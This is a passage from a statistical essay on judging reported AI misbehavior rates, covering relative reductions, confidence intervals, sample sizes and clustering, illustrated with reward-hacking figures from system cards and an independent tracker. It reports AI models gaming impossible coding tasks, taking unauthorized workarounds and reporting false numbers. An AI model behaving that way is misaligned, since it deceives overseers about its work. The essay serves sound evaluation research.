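Relative reductions can still be worth reporting. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes relative effects as generally more stable than absolute ones across different levels of baseline risk, and so easier to apply elsewhere. A drug that halves the death rate among very sick patients may also halve it among healthier ones, although it saves far fewer of them. The guideline still asks for both measures, because a relative effect alone can lead people to overstate the benefit when the outcome is rare. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) notes that clinical guidelines and regulators also explicitly recommend both.

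For AI misbehavior the argument goes like this. Suppose that a share *t* of tasks contains a trap, that the old model games 80% of the traps it meets and the new model 28%, and that neither games anything else. The rates over all tasks are then:

old model: *t* × 80%

new model: *t* × 28%

Dividing one rate by the other removes *t*, the share of tasks that contain a trap. In a test where every task has a trap, the rates are 80% and 28%. In ordinary work where one task in 50 has a trap, they are 1.6% and 0.56%. The relative reduction is 65% in both settings, but the absolute reduction is 52 percentage points in the test and only 1.04 in ordinary work. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (2022) proves that if the ratio is the same in two populations, the difference generally is not, unless the treatment has no average effect or some stronger assumption holds. A developer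 who has tested only on tasks with traps is therefore more likely to be right about the ratio in ordinary use than about the difference.

But the cancellation holds only under several conditions. Both models must meet traps equally often, which fails if people give the new model harder work because it is more capable. Either the traps in ordinary work must resemble those in the test, or the improvement must be the same for every kind of trap. Any misbehavior outside the traps must also have fallen by the same proportion. Suppose the old model misbehaves in another 1.6% of ordinary tasks, in a way that the test does not cover and training did not change. Its total rate is then 3.2% and the new model's is 2.16%, so the reduction in ordinary use is about a third instead of 65%.

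Even in medicine, statisticians disagree about how far ratios deserve their reputation for varying less than differences do. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that others have challenged the arguments for it, partly because the usual tests can be expected to find variation in differences more readily than in odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) records that some researchers consider odds ratios more likely to stay constant when the outcome is common, as gaming is in many of these tests. A fall from 80% to 28% cuts the rate by 65%, but it cuts the odds by 90%, from 4 to about 0.39. If the odds ratio stayed the same in ordinary use, a baseline of 0.1% would fall to about 0.01%, and the 65%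 figure would understate the improvement.

The Claude 4 table offers a rough check because it compares the same models on several measures. On the corrected figures, Opus 4's relative reductions range from 35% to 80%, a little over a twofold difference, while its absolute reductions range from 2 to 61 percentage points, about a thirtyfold difference. This gives some support to the view that ratios are steadier, but not to using a single ratio for all purposes. On the impossible tasks, Sonnet 3.7's rate was about the same with and without the anti-hack prompt, yet Opus 4's reduction was 76% with the prompt and 35% without it. On the same hack-prone problems, Opus 4's reduction was 80% when measured by the classifier and 43% when measured by the hidden tests. Some of this spread may be chance, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much without the run counts.

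A developer could test whether the 65% reduction holds at other starting rates by running both models on several sets of tasks where the old model's rate differs widely, say 80%, 20% and 2%. The definition of misbehavior and the grader would have to stay the same throughout. If the new model's rate stayed near 35% of the old one's on every set, within the limits of chance, readers would have a reason to apply the 65% to their own work. If the ratio rose toward 1 as the traps became rarer or subtler, they would know not to. The sets with low starting rates would need the most runs, and the most useful of these would consist of ordinary tasks not chosen for their traps.

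Even when a ratio of risks holds exactly in a new population, using it requires a baseline risk for that population. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) illustrates this with data from a US screening trial and a national health survey. The ratio of risks was nearly the same under different assumptions, but the risks themselves differed. When the researchers assumed that the trial's risks applied directly to the wider population, they underestimated deaths over six years by about 7%. The method based on the ratio avoided that error, but it required either outcome data from the wider population or a reasonable model of its baseline risk.

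Doctors informally estimate a patient's risk with treatment by multiplying a published risk ratio by their estimate of the patient's risk without it. A company that uses coding agents could do the same. If it audits 1,000 of the old model's tasks and finds that 20 were gamed, it could apply a reported 65% reduction and expect about 7 gamed tasks in the next 1,000 with the new model. It could then audit the new model's work to check the prediction.

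## How far chance alone can move a rate from a small sample

If the new model's true rate is exactly 0.7%, an audit of 1,000 tasks will find 7 gamed tasks on average, but the count will vary by chance and fall between 3 and 12 about 94% of the time. Two auditors could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions about the developer's claim. An auditor who found 12 might think it exaggerated, while one who found 3 might think it modest.

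How far chance can move a rate depends on the number of runs and on the rate itself. The calculation is simple if the runs are independent, so this section starts by assuming they are. Several attempts at one task usually aren't independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger than this calculation gives.

### The standard error of a rate

Score a run as 1 if the grader flags it and 0 if not, and let *p* be the true misbehavior rate, which is also the average score. A flagged run lies 1 − *p* above the average and occurs with probability *p*. An unflagged run lies *p* below it and occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore:

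*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of flagged runs among *n* has a variance of *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true rate *p* is unknown, so the textbook method uses the observed rate instead. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that rate, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its center. If an older model games 20 of 100 runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes 400 runs and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000.

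### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

With 1 flagged run in 40, the textbook interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, although no rate can be negative. The interval is unreliable because its standard error is calculated from the observed rate. When chance makes that rate too low, the standard error is also too low, and the interval is too narrow.

If the true rate is 2%, a test of 40 runs will produce no flagged runs 45% of the time. In each of those tests, the supposed 95% interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Across all 40-run tests, the interval therefore contains the true rate only about 55% of the time.

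The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *r*:

(*r* − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

This is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. Writing *z* for 1.96:

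middle = (*r* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a newer model that games 7 of 100 runs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. *z*²/*n* is 3.8416/100, or 0.0384, so the divisor in both formulas is 1.0384.
2. The middle is (0.07 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.0859.
3. The sum under the root is 0.000651 + 0.000096 = 0.000747, and its square root is 0.02733.
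4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.02733 / 1.0384 = 0.0516.

For 7 flagged runs in 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, while the textbook method gives 2.0% to 12.0%. The Wilson interval sits higher because it allows for a low count being partly luck. It runs from 0.4% to 12.9% for 1 flagged run in 40, and from 13.3% to 28.9% for the older model's 20 in 100, which is close to the textbook interval.

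### The margin around a percentage reduction

A drop from 20 gamed runs in 100 to 7 in 100 is a 65% reduction, or a ratio of 0.35. Random variation isn't symmetric around a ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Statisticians therefore calculate the interval on the natural logarithm of the ratio, where halving and doubling are steps of equal size, and then convert its ends back to ratios.

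A small error in a rate changes its logarithm by about the same proportion, so the standard error of the logarithm is roughly the standard error of the rate divided by the rate. For *x* flagged runs out of *n*, the square of this is 1/*x* − 1/*n*. Adding the squares for the two models and taking the root gives:

√(1/7 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100) = 0.416

The logarithm of 0.35 is −1.050, and 1.96 × 0.416 is 0.815, so the interval on the log scale runs from −1.865 to −0.235. Converting back gives a ratio between 0.155 and 0.791, so the reduction is 65%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 85%. A developer with these results could report "65% less likely" when the true reduction was only 25%. With 1,000 runs of each model and the same two rates, the interval would run from 55% to 73%.

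The formula depends mostly on the two models' counts of flagged runs, especially the smaller count. In the test with 100 runs of each model, the newer model's seven flagged runs account for over three quarters of the squared error. If the developer fixes more of the problem, the next test will flag fewer runs, and the percentage reduction will be harder to estimate precisely.

Miller calculates the standard error of a difference in percentage points by adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root. The result here is 4.7 points, so the reduction of 13 points has an interval from about 4 to 22. That interval excludes zero even though the two models' separate Wilson intervals overlap slightly, between 13.3% and 13.7%. Readers who compare error bars by eye can therefore dismiss a real difference because the bars overlap slightly, although the difference is usually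 clear when they don't overlap.

If both models attempted the same 100 tasks once each, the developer can compare them task by task. Suppose the older model also hacked all seven tasks that the newer one hacked. Then the models differed on 13 tasks, which only the older model hacked, and the interval for the 13-point reduction narrows to between 6 and 20 points. This calculation requires the results for each task, which a reader can't work out from the two rates.

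### Estimating a hidden sample size from rounded rates

Readers can sometimes infer an unreported sample size from the reported rates. In a test of 40 runs, each run is worth 2.5 percentage points, so every rate is a multiple of 2.5%. In its cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported how often five models hacked coding tasks that it had made impossible to solve honestly. The rates below are Anthropic's, and the counts are calculated from them on the assumption of 40 runs.

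| Model | Hacking rate, no added prompt | Count if 40 runs | Hacking rate, anti-hack prompt | Count if 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 20 | 23% | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 16 | 28% | 11 |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 22 | 35% | 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 21 | 20% | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 12 | 23% | 9 |

All ten rates fit 40 runs, with 22.5% rounded up to 23%, 27.5% to 28% and 52.5% to 53%. Only about two in five whole percentages are possible with 40 runs, so ten unrelated percentages would all fit about once in 10,000 tries. No smaller number of runs fits all ten rates. Sixty runs would also fit, since 14 of 60 is 23.3% and 32 of 60 is 53.3%. Eighty would fit only if all ten counts were even, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

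Anthropic used the same kind of test for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected users. It shows the results as a chart with 95% intervals, but its description of the test doesn't give the number of runs. *Reward Hacking*, a page on a personal wiki about the model, gives the charted rates as 37.5% without the anti-hack prompt and 20.0% with it, against 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's text doesn't contain these percentages, so the wiki is the only source for them. If they are right, only multiples of 40 runs fit all four rates below 250 runs. Sixty runs would not fit, because 22 of 60 is 36.7% and 23 of 60 is 38.3%.

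This makes 40 a reasonable guess but doesn't prove it. Anthropic could have run each of 40 tasks several times and counted the tasks on which the model ever hacked, or it could have made 80 runs and happened to get even counts. The corrected Claude 4 rates on an earlier version of the test, which included 51% and 19%, cannot come from 40 runs. The method can also fail to find a total. The wiki gives rates of 13.3% and 3.8% for Mythos Preview, and 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6, on a test in which models operate software through its screens and menus. No single total up to 150 produces all four rates, so Anthropic either made more than 150 runs or used different totals for different conditions.

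If there were 40 runs per condition, the Wilson interval without the anti-hack prompt is 24% to 53% for Mythos Preview and 31% to 60% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate is 17% lower in relative terms, with an interval from 51% lower to 41% higher. With the prompt, its rate is 47% lower, with an interval from 74% lower to 12% higher. Neither comparison would rule out that the two models hack equally often. Anthropic claims only "slightly lower rates" in the chart's caption, but states in the main text that Mythos Preview hacks at lower rates than all of its previous models.

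If the wiki is right, Opus 4.6's rate with the anti-hack prompt was 23% in its own card and 37.5% in the later chart. Out of 40 runs, that is 9 hacks against 15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Anthropic may also have changed the test in between. Compared with the earlier 23%, Mythos Preview's 20% would have been an improvement of one fewer hack in 40 runs. Haiku 4.5's earlier rate of 30% without the prompt is lower than the 37.5% given for Mythos Preview, but the difference is only three hacks in 40 runs.

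### When a test finds nothing

A perfect score leaves no flagged runs from which to calculate a standard error, but it still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test, its true misbehavior rate could still be about 3%. At any higher rate, the test would have caught at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

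In May 2026, Anthropic reported a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of whether a model reports flawed results. The testers gave the model data with a few faulty points to analyze, often together with code that handled them badly, for example by treating a broken measurement as zero. The model passed if it noticed the problem and fixed it before reporting the requested number. Earlier models often noticed the problem but reported the number anyway, whereas Anthropic says Opus 4.8 "never reports false numbers" on this test. The system card's account of the test doesn't give the number of runs. Even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 6% if there were 50 runs, or about 0.3% if there were 1,000.

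Opus 4.8 also had a perfect score on a test with deliberately misleading code, in which the model had to trace a value through several files. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, answered incorrectly 25% of the time. Even on a test of 20 problems, a perfect score would be strong evidence that Opus 4.8 had improved on that rate, because a model with a true error rate of 25% would make no mistakes only 0.3% of the time. It would be weak evidence that the errors had nearly disappeared, since a model with a true error rate of 10% would get a perfect score about one time in eight.

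Anthropic published the denominator for a test of whether models help to produce fraudulent science. Sonnet 4.6 helped in none of 90 scenarios and Opus 4.6 in 1 of 90. By the rule of three, Sonnet 4.6's rate could be as high as 3.3%, and the Wilson interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 0.2% to 6.0%. We can't tell from these results which model is safer. If the two models were identical and one failure occurred in total, it would be equally likely to come from either one.

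By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which it occurs. That is 300 runs for a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs and 30,000 for one that occurs in 0.01%. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model in coding tools. The test missed the most worrying behaviors, which appeared only later, in monitored use by staff. One reason Anthropic gives is that many of the worst behaviors are rare, so testers need a large number of transcripts to find them.

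More runs lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Anthropic based its automated behavior scores for Opus 4.6 on around 100,000 model queries and warned that these were certain to miss some very rare failures. If the queries were independent and none showed a given failure, the bound would be 0.003%, which still allows up to 300 failures in ten million uses.

### How many runs a comparison needs

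Miller advises evaluators to work out in advance whether a test is large enough to answer their question. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that for a real effect of a chosen size, 80% of repeated tests would produce a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero.

The estimated difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors for that to happen. Since the estimate will sometimes fall short of the true difference, the true difference has to be larger still, and another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of success to 80%. The true difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors. For a baseline rate *p*₁ and a new rate *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each model is:

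*n* = 2.8² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a 65% reduction, the answer depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | New rate | Runs needed per model | Flagged runs expected, older model | Flagged runs expected, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | about 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.5% | about 230 | 23 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.35% | about 2,500 | 25 | 9 |

The number of runs grows more than eightyfold from the first row to the last, but the number of flagged runs changes little. When the baseline rate is low, the developer needs enough runs for the older model to misbehave about 25 times. The formula uses the bell curve, which is a rough approximation when only five flagged runs are expected, so a careful tester would add some runs in the first row.

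These numbers are needed to show that there was any reduction, and showing that it was close to 65% takes far more runs. In the example with rates of 20% and 7%, even 1,000 runs of each model left an interval for the reduction from 55% to 73%.

Smaller improvements are also much harder to detect. If the true rates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on impossible tasks were 45% and 37.5%, a test would need about 670 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 40 runs of each, the chance would be about 10%. The observed gap in the smaller test would also have to exceed about 21 points to be statistically significant, nearly three times the true gap of 7.5, so any significant improvement it found would be exaggerated. Developers who announce only the significant results from small tests will therefore tend to announce larger improvements than later tests find.

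### Many small tests that agree

Developers can object that they rely on the agreement of many tests, not on a single small test. The sign test is a simple way to check how strong that agreement is. It counts how often each model did better and ignores the size of the differences. If the two models behave alike, each is equally likely to do better on any given test, apart from ties.

Suppose eight organizations each write 40 tasks of their own and grade them by their own methods. All eight find a lower rate for the new model, but none of the eight confidence intervals for the difference excludes zero. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, there would be a 2 in 256 chance, or 0.8%, that all eight tests favored the same one. Dismissing all eight results as inconclusive would therefore be a mistake.

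The sign test ignores the size of each difference. If the true rates were 45% and 37.5%, each test of 40 runs per model would favor the new model about three times in four, and all eight would do so only about one time in ten. Combining the 320 runs of each model would give a clear result about half the time. A developer with many small tests therefore helps readers more by publishing the counts from each, so that they can combine them.

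A developer's own tests, like those behind the six Claude 4 hacking rates, are seldom independent of one another. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on more than 100 coding tasks for six qualities, including caution with destructive commands, checking its work and honesty. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all six. The 1 in 64 chance of winning six independent 50-50 comparisons doesn't apply, because all six scores come from the same tasks. An agent that happens to read the right file early in a run will probably look more careful, more efficient and more adaptable.

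How much this matters depends on how strongly the six scores are correlated. If they always moved together, they would amount to one test, and an equally good model would lead on all six half the time. If half of the chance variation in each score were common to all six, each lead would be the difference between a random draw of its own and a seventh draw shared by all. An equally good model would then lead on every score only if the shared draw were the lowest of the seven, which has a probability of 1 in 7. Leading on all six would therefore be weak evidence that the new model is better.

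The sign test also counts a negligible lead as a full win. Anthropic notes that all three models were close to the maximum score for adaptability and honesty, so two of the six wins may have been narrow.

Scores that share a grader can agree for reasons unrelated to the models' behavior. When Anthropic introduced these six scores in the card for Opus 4.6, it used Opus 4.5 to grade every transcript on all of them. If the grader rates runs more favorably when they end with a confident summary, for example, a model that writes such summaries could do better on all six scores. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that most of the evaluators in that model's alignment tests came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

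Agreement between graders is stronger evidence when the graders differ. In its broad behavioral audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to conduct and judge one set of investigations and Mythos Preview itself for another. The choice of model changed the details but not the overall trends, and no measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model under one judge and significantly better under the other. But both judges were Anthropic's own models. For Sonnet 4.6, the company also ran Petri, its public auditing tool, with graders from three different providers and averaged their scores. That should reduce any bias specific to one model family, but all three graders scored the same 362 investigations of each model, so an unrepresentative set of conversations would still affect every score.

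A fair count must include the tests on which the new model did worse. Opus 4.6 had lower rates than Opus 4.5 on both versions of the impossible coding tasks, so a count of only those results would favor the new model every time. But Anthropic reported in the same system card that Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to take unauthorized workarounds when operating software through its screens and menus, even when told not to.

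## Many runs of a few scenarios

A developer that runs 25 scenarios 40 times each gets 1,000 results, but it has tried the model in only 25 situations. The usual confidence interval treats these as 1,000 independent results, which is right only if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones. They usually are more alike, because every run of a scenario has the same trap, instructions and hints. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task on which an agent made the same mistaken assumption in many runs, each of which counted as hacking.

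If the hypothetical newer model's 18 flagged runs all come from four tasks that it games every time, the result is effectively 4 gamed tasks out of 40. The 95% interval around its 10% rate is then 4% to 23%, instead of 6% to 14%.

### The design effect

Suppose each scenario gets *m* runs, each result has variance *v*, and any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the scenario's total is *m* × *v* from the runs themselves, plus *r* × *v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the scenario's average:

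variance = (*v* / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The first factor is the variance that *m* independent runs would have. The second, the design effect, measures how much the correlation inflates that variance. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information.

With 25 scenarios, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 250 runs therefore carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The table gives the effective sample size of a test with 25 scenarios for other correlations and numbers of runs per scenario.

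| Correlation *r* | 10 runs each (250) | 40 runs each (1,000) | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 132 | 204 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the last 750 runs add about as much information as three independent runs. However often the scenarios are repeated, this test can't provide more information than 50 independent runs, which is the number of scenarios divided by the correlation. For a model with a 20% misbehavior rate, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points with 1,000 of these runs, compared with ±2.5 points with 1,000 independent runs.

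For yes-or-no results, *r* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. A model with a 50% rate might game half the scenarios every time and the others never, in which case *r* is 1 and repeating a scenario adds no information about the rate. It might instead game every scenario half the time, in which case *r* is 0 and each repeat is as informative as a run on a new scenario.

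NIST found a milder contrast of this kind in two sets of questions from a reasoning benchmark. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table problem to the next. Repeating the table problems would therefore add less information than repeating the logic questions.

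### Measuring the correlation from the results

An analyst doesn't have to guess *r*, because the results show how often runs of the same scenario agree. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which the social sciences developed for data that come in groups:

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *s* is 1 for a flagged run and 0 for any other, and *s̄* is the overall rate. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same scenario. A pair adds to the sum when both runs were flagged or neither was, and subtracts from it when only one was. If the runs are independent, the pairs roughly cancel out and the usual standard error is about right. If all runs of a scenario end the same way, each scenario counts as one observation.

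Miller calculated the usual and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on benchmarks with grouped questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so the DROP questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent questions would. Results from repeated runs of the same scenario probably agree more than results from related questions in these benchmarks.

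When each question is asked several times, Miller's advice is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. He rejects calculating it from all the answers pooled together.

### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt the same eight scenarios 20 times.

| Scenario | Older model, runs gamed | Newer model, runs gamed | Difference |
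|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| C | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 80 of 160 (50%) | 56 of 160 (35%) | 24 (15 points) |

Rates vary far more between scenarios than between models. The older model's eight rates have a standard deviation of about 41 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 14.5 points for its average. Treating the 160 runs as independent would give 4.0 points. The newer model's standard error is 13.6 points. If an analyst treats the two averages as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(14.5² + 13.6²) = 19.9 points. The interval for the 15-point reduction then runs from −24 to 54 points, which includes both a 24-point increase and a 54-point reduction.

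But both models gamed scenario A nearly every time and scenario H never. Miller's paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting one model's result from the other's within each scenario. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 2.8 runs out of 20, or 14 points, so the standard error of their average is 5.0 points. The interval now extends from 5 to 25 points, and the developer has not made a single extra run. (With only eight scenarios, a careful analyst would multiply the standard error by about 2.4 instead of 1.96, giving 3 to 27 points.)

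An analyst who ignored both the clustering and the pairing would get an interval of 4 to 26 points. Ignoring the clustering makes the interval too narrow and ignoring the pairing makes it too wide, and with these numbers the two errors happen to nearly cancel. An interval for one model's rate involves no pairing, so ignoring the clustering would leave it too narrow.

Pairing helps most when the two models find the same scenarios tempting:

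paired SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B

The correlation between the table's two columns is 0.94, so pairing helps a lot. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing would halve the variance and narrow the interval by about 30%. (Miller's worked example gives a one-third reduction in variance, but his formula gives a half.) A developer that wants to keep its scenarios secret can still publish the two standard errors and the correlation, which are all readers need to calculate the paired interval.

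### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

The interval from 5 to 25 points applies to the wider population of scenarios from which these eight came. For the eight themselves, the only uncertainty is how the models' choices vary from run to run, and the interval is 8 to 22 points. NIST's distinction between a fixed set of questions and the population of similar ones matters most when a developer decides how to spend its next batch of runs. If the pattern in the table held, quadrupling the test would give these intervals for the reduction:

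| Test | These exact scenarios | Scenarios like them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios, 20 runs each | 8 to 22 points | 5 to 25 points |
| 8 scenarios, 80 runs each | 11 to 19 points | 7 to 23 points |
| 32 scenarios, 20 runs each | 11 to 19 points | 10 to 20 points |

How the developer adds runs makes no difference to the interval for the exact scenarios, but new scenarios narrow the interval for similar scenarios much more than extra runs of the original eight do. Even with unlimited runs of those eight, the second interval would remain about 13 points wide.

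Extra runs help at first. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition could lower it only to about 6.6.

A developer checking whether a known fault has returned cares about the exact scenarios, and should repeat them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. But a claim that a model is "less likely to game tests" also covers scenarios outside the test. Apollo Research's count of 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs came from a single task. It gives a very precise estimate of Astra's behavior on that task, but is only one observation of how Astra behaves across tasks of the same kind.

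### Hierarchical models

The main alternative to clustered standard errors is a hierarchical model, which estimates a rate for every scenario and the spread between scenarios at the same time. A simple version assumes that scenario *c* has its own rate *p*_c and that the log-odds of these rates follow a bell curve:

flagged runs in scenario *c* ~ Binomial(*m*, *p*_c)

log-odds of *p*_c ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*)

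The center *μ* describes a typical scenario, and *τ* describes how much scenarios differ. In the Bayesian form, the analyst also states in advance which values of *μ* and *τ* are plausible (the prior), then uses the data to update it. This produces a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right.

Partial pooling estimates the rates for all the scenarios together, so each estimate also uses data from the others. Suppose the average rate is 10% and a model games one scenario in all three of its runs. The rate from those runs alone is 100%. A simplified hierarchical model estimates the scenario's rate at about 78% if the correlation within scenarios is 0.5, and at about 33% if the correlation is 0.1, because three flagged runs are then more likely to be due to chance.

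In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package from AISI for fitting such models. They accept Miller's error bars as a starting point but object that his methods need roughly 20 to 30 data points in each group. Testers often have fewer, because a single task on some agentic tests can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The package can also handle several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two subjects.

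The usual objection is that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that an explicit assumption can at least be criticized, and they recommend mild priors that the data can easily overturn. That answer is weaker when a test has only a few scenarios, because they contain little information about *τ* and the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. They accept equivalence when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but a model with very few runs has a wide interval that could contain almost any other.

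*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-and-answer tests and an agentic test. The methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between models where none existed. The cluster bootstrap repeatedly redraws whole groups of results at random and recalculates the answer. It allowed for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning effort affects scores were four times less sensitive to this. This is useful evidence, though the comparison promotes the HiBayES package, and priors make estimates steadier even when they don't make them more accurate.

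NIST tried a closely related statistical technique, mixed models, on 22 language models. Developers already use such methods for other purposes. *LearnLM* (2024), on a version of Google's Gemini for education, used hierarchical regressions because each participant rated the systems several times, and treating the ratings as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) keeps to conventional intervals, though it concedes that one of its own recommendations counts in favor of Bayesian methods. It considers the choice between the two far less important than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty. That seems right for a balanced test with a few dozen scenarios, since either method would correct most of the false precision.

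### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests that includes one for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives hacking rates over 25 scenarios for five models. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

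Gray Swan's announcement and the article both omit the number of runs per scenario, any confidence interval and the identity of the grader. The announcement gives 0.7% as the lowest rate and lists GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models, so the two accounts may be based on different versions of the results.

If each reported rate is a plain share of runs, and every scenario and model had the same number of runs, then a rate of 4.1% requires at least 27 runs of each scenario, and matching all the reported rates requires at least 29. That would be at least 725 runs per model. The table compares the 95% Wilson intervals for 725 independent runs with those for an effective sample size of 25, the worst case, in which repeating a scenario adds no information.

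| Model | Reported rate | Interval if worth 725 runs | Interval if worth 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% | 0% to 15% |
| Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2.9% to 5.8% | 1% to 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 47% to 55% | 33% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 59% to 66% | 43% to 79% |

The three models with low rates and the two with high rates differ by more than 46 points. Even in the worst case, chance in the choice of scenarios is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

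These figures are not enough to judge the smaller gaps. With 725 runs, 4.1% would be 30 flagged runs, and 29 could come from one scenario that the model gamed every time. Without that scenario, its rate would be about 0.1%, below Astra's. Grok's lead over Gemini would be clear with 725 independent runs but not with 25. If both models faced the same scenarios, a paired comparison might show whether the lead is real. Gray Swan says it makes its underlying results public, and anyone with the rates for each scenario could make that comparison.

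Some coverage claimed more than any of these intervals supports. *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, in the Austrian newspaper Heute, said that Grok and Gemini use unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks, but the figures describe 25 scenarios. A rate near 50% could mean that a model games half of those scenarios every time or all of them half the time.

### What a count adds

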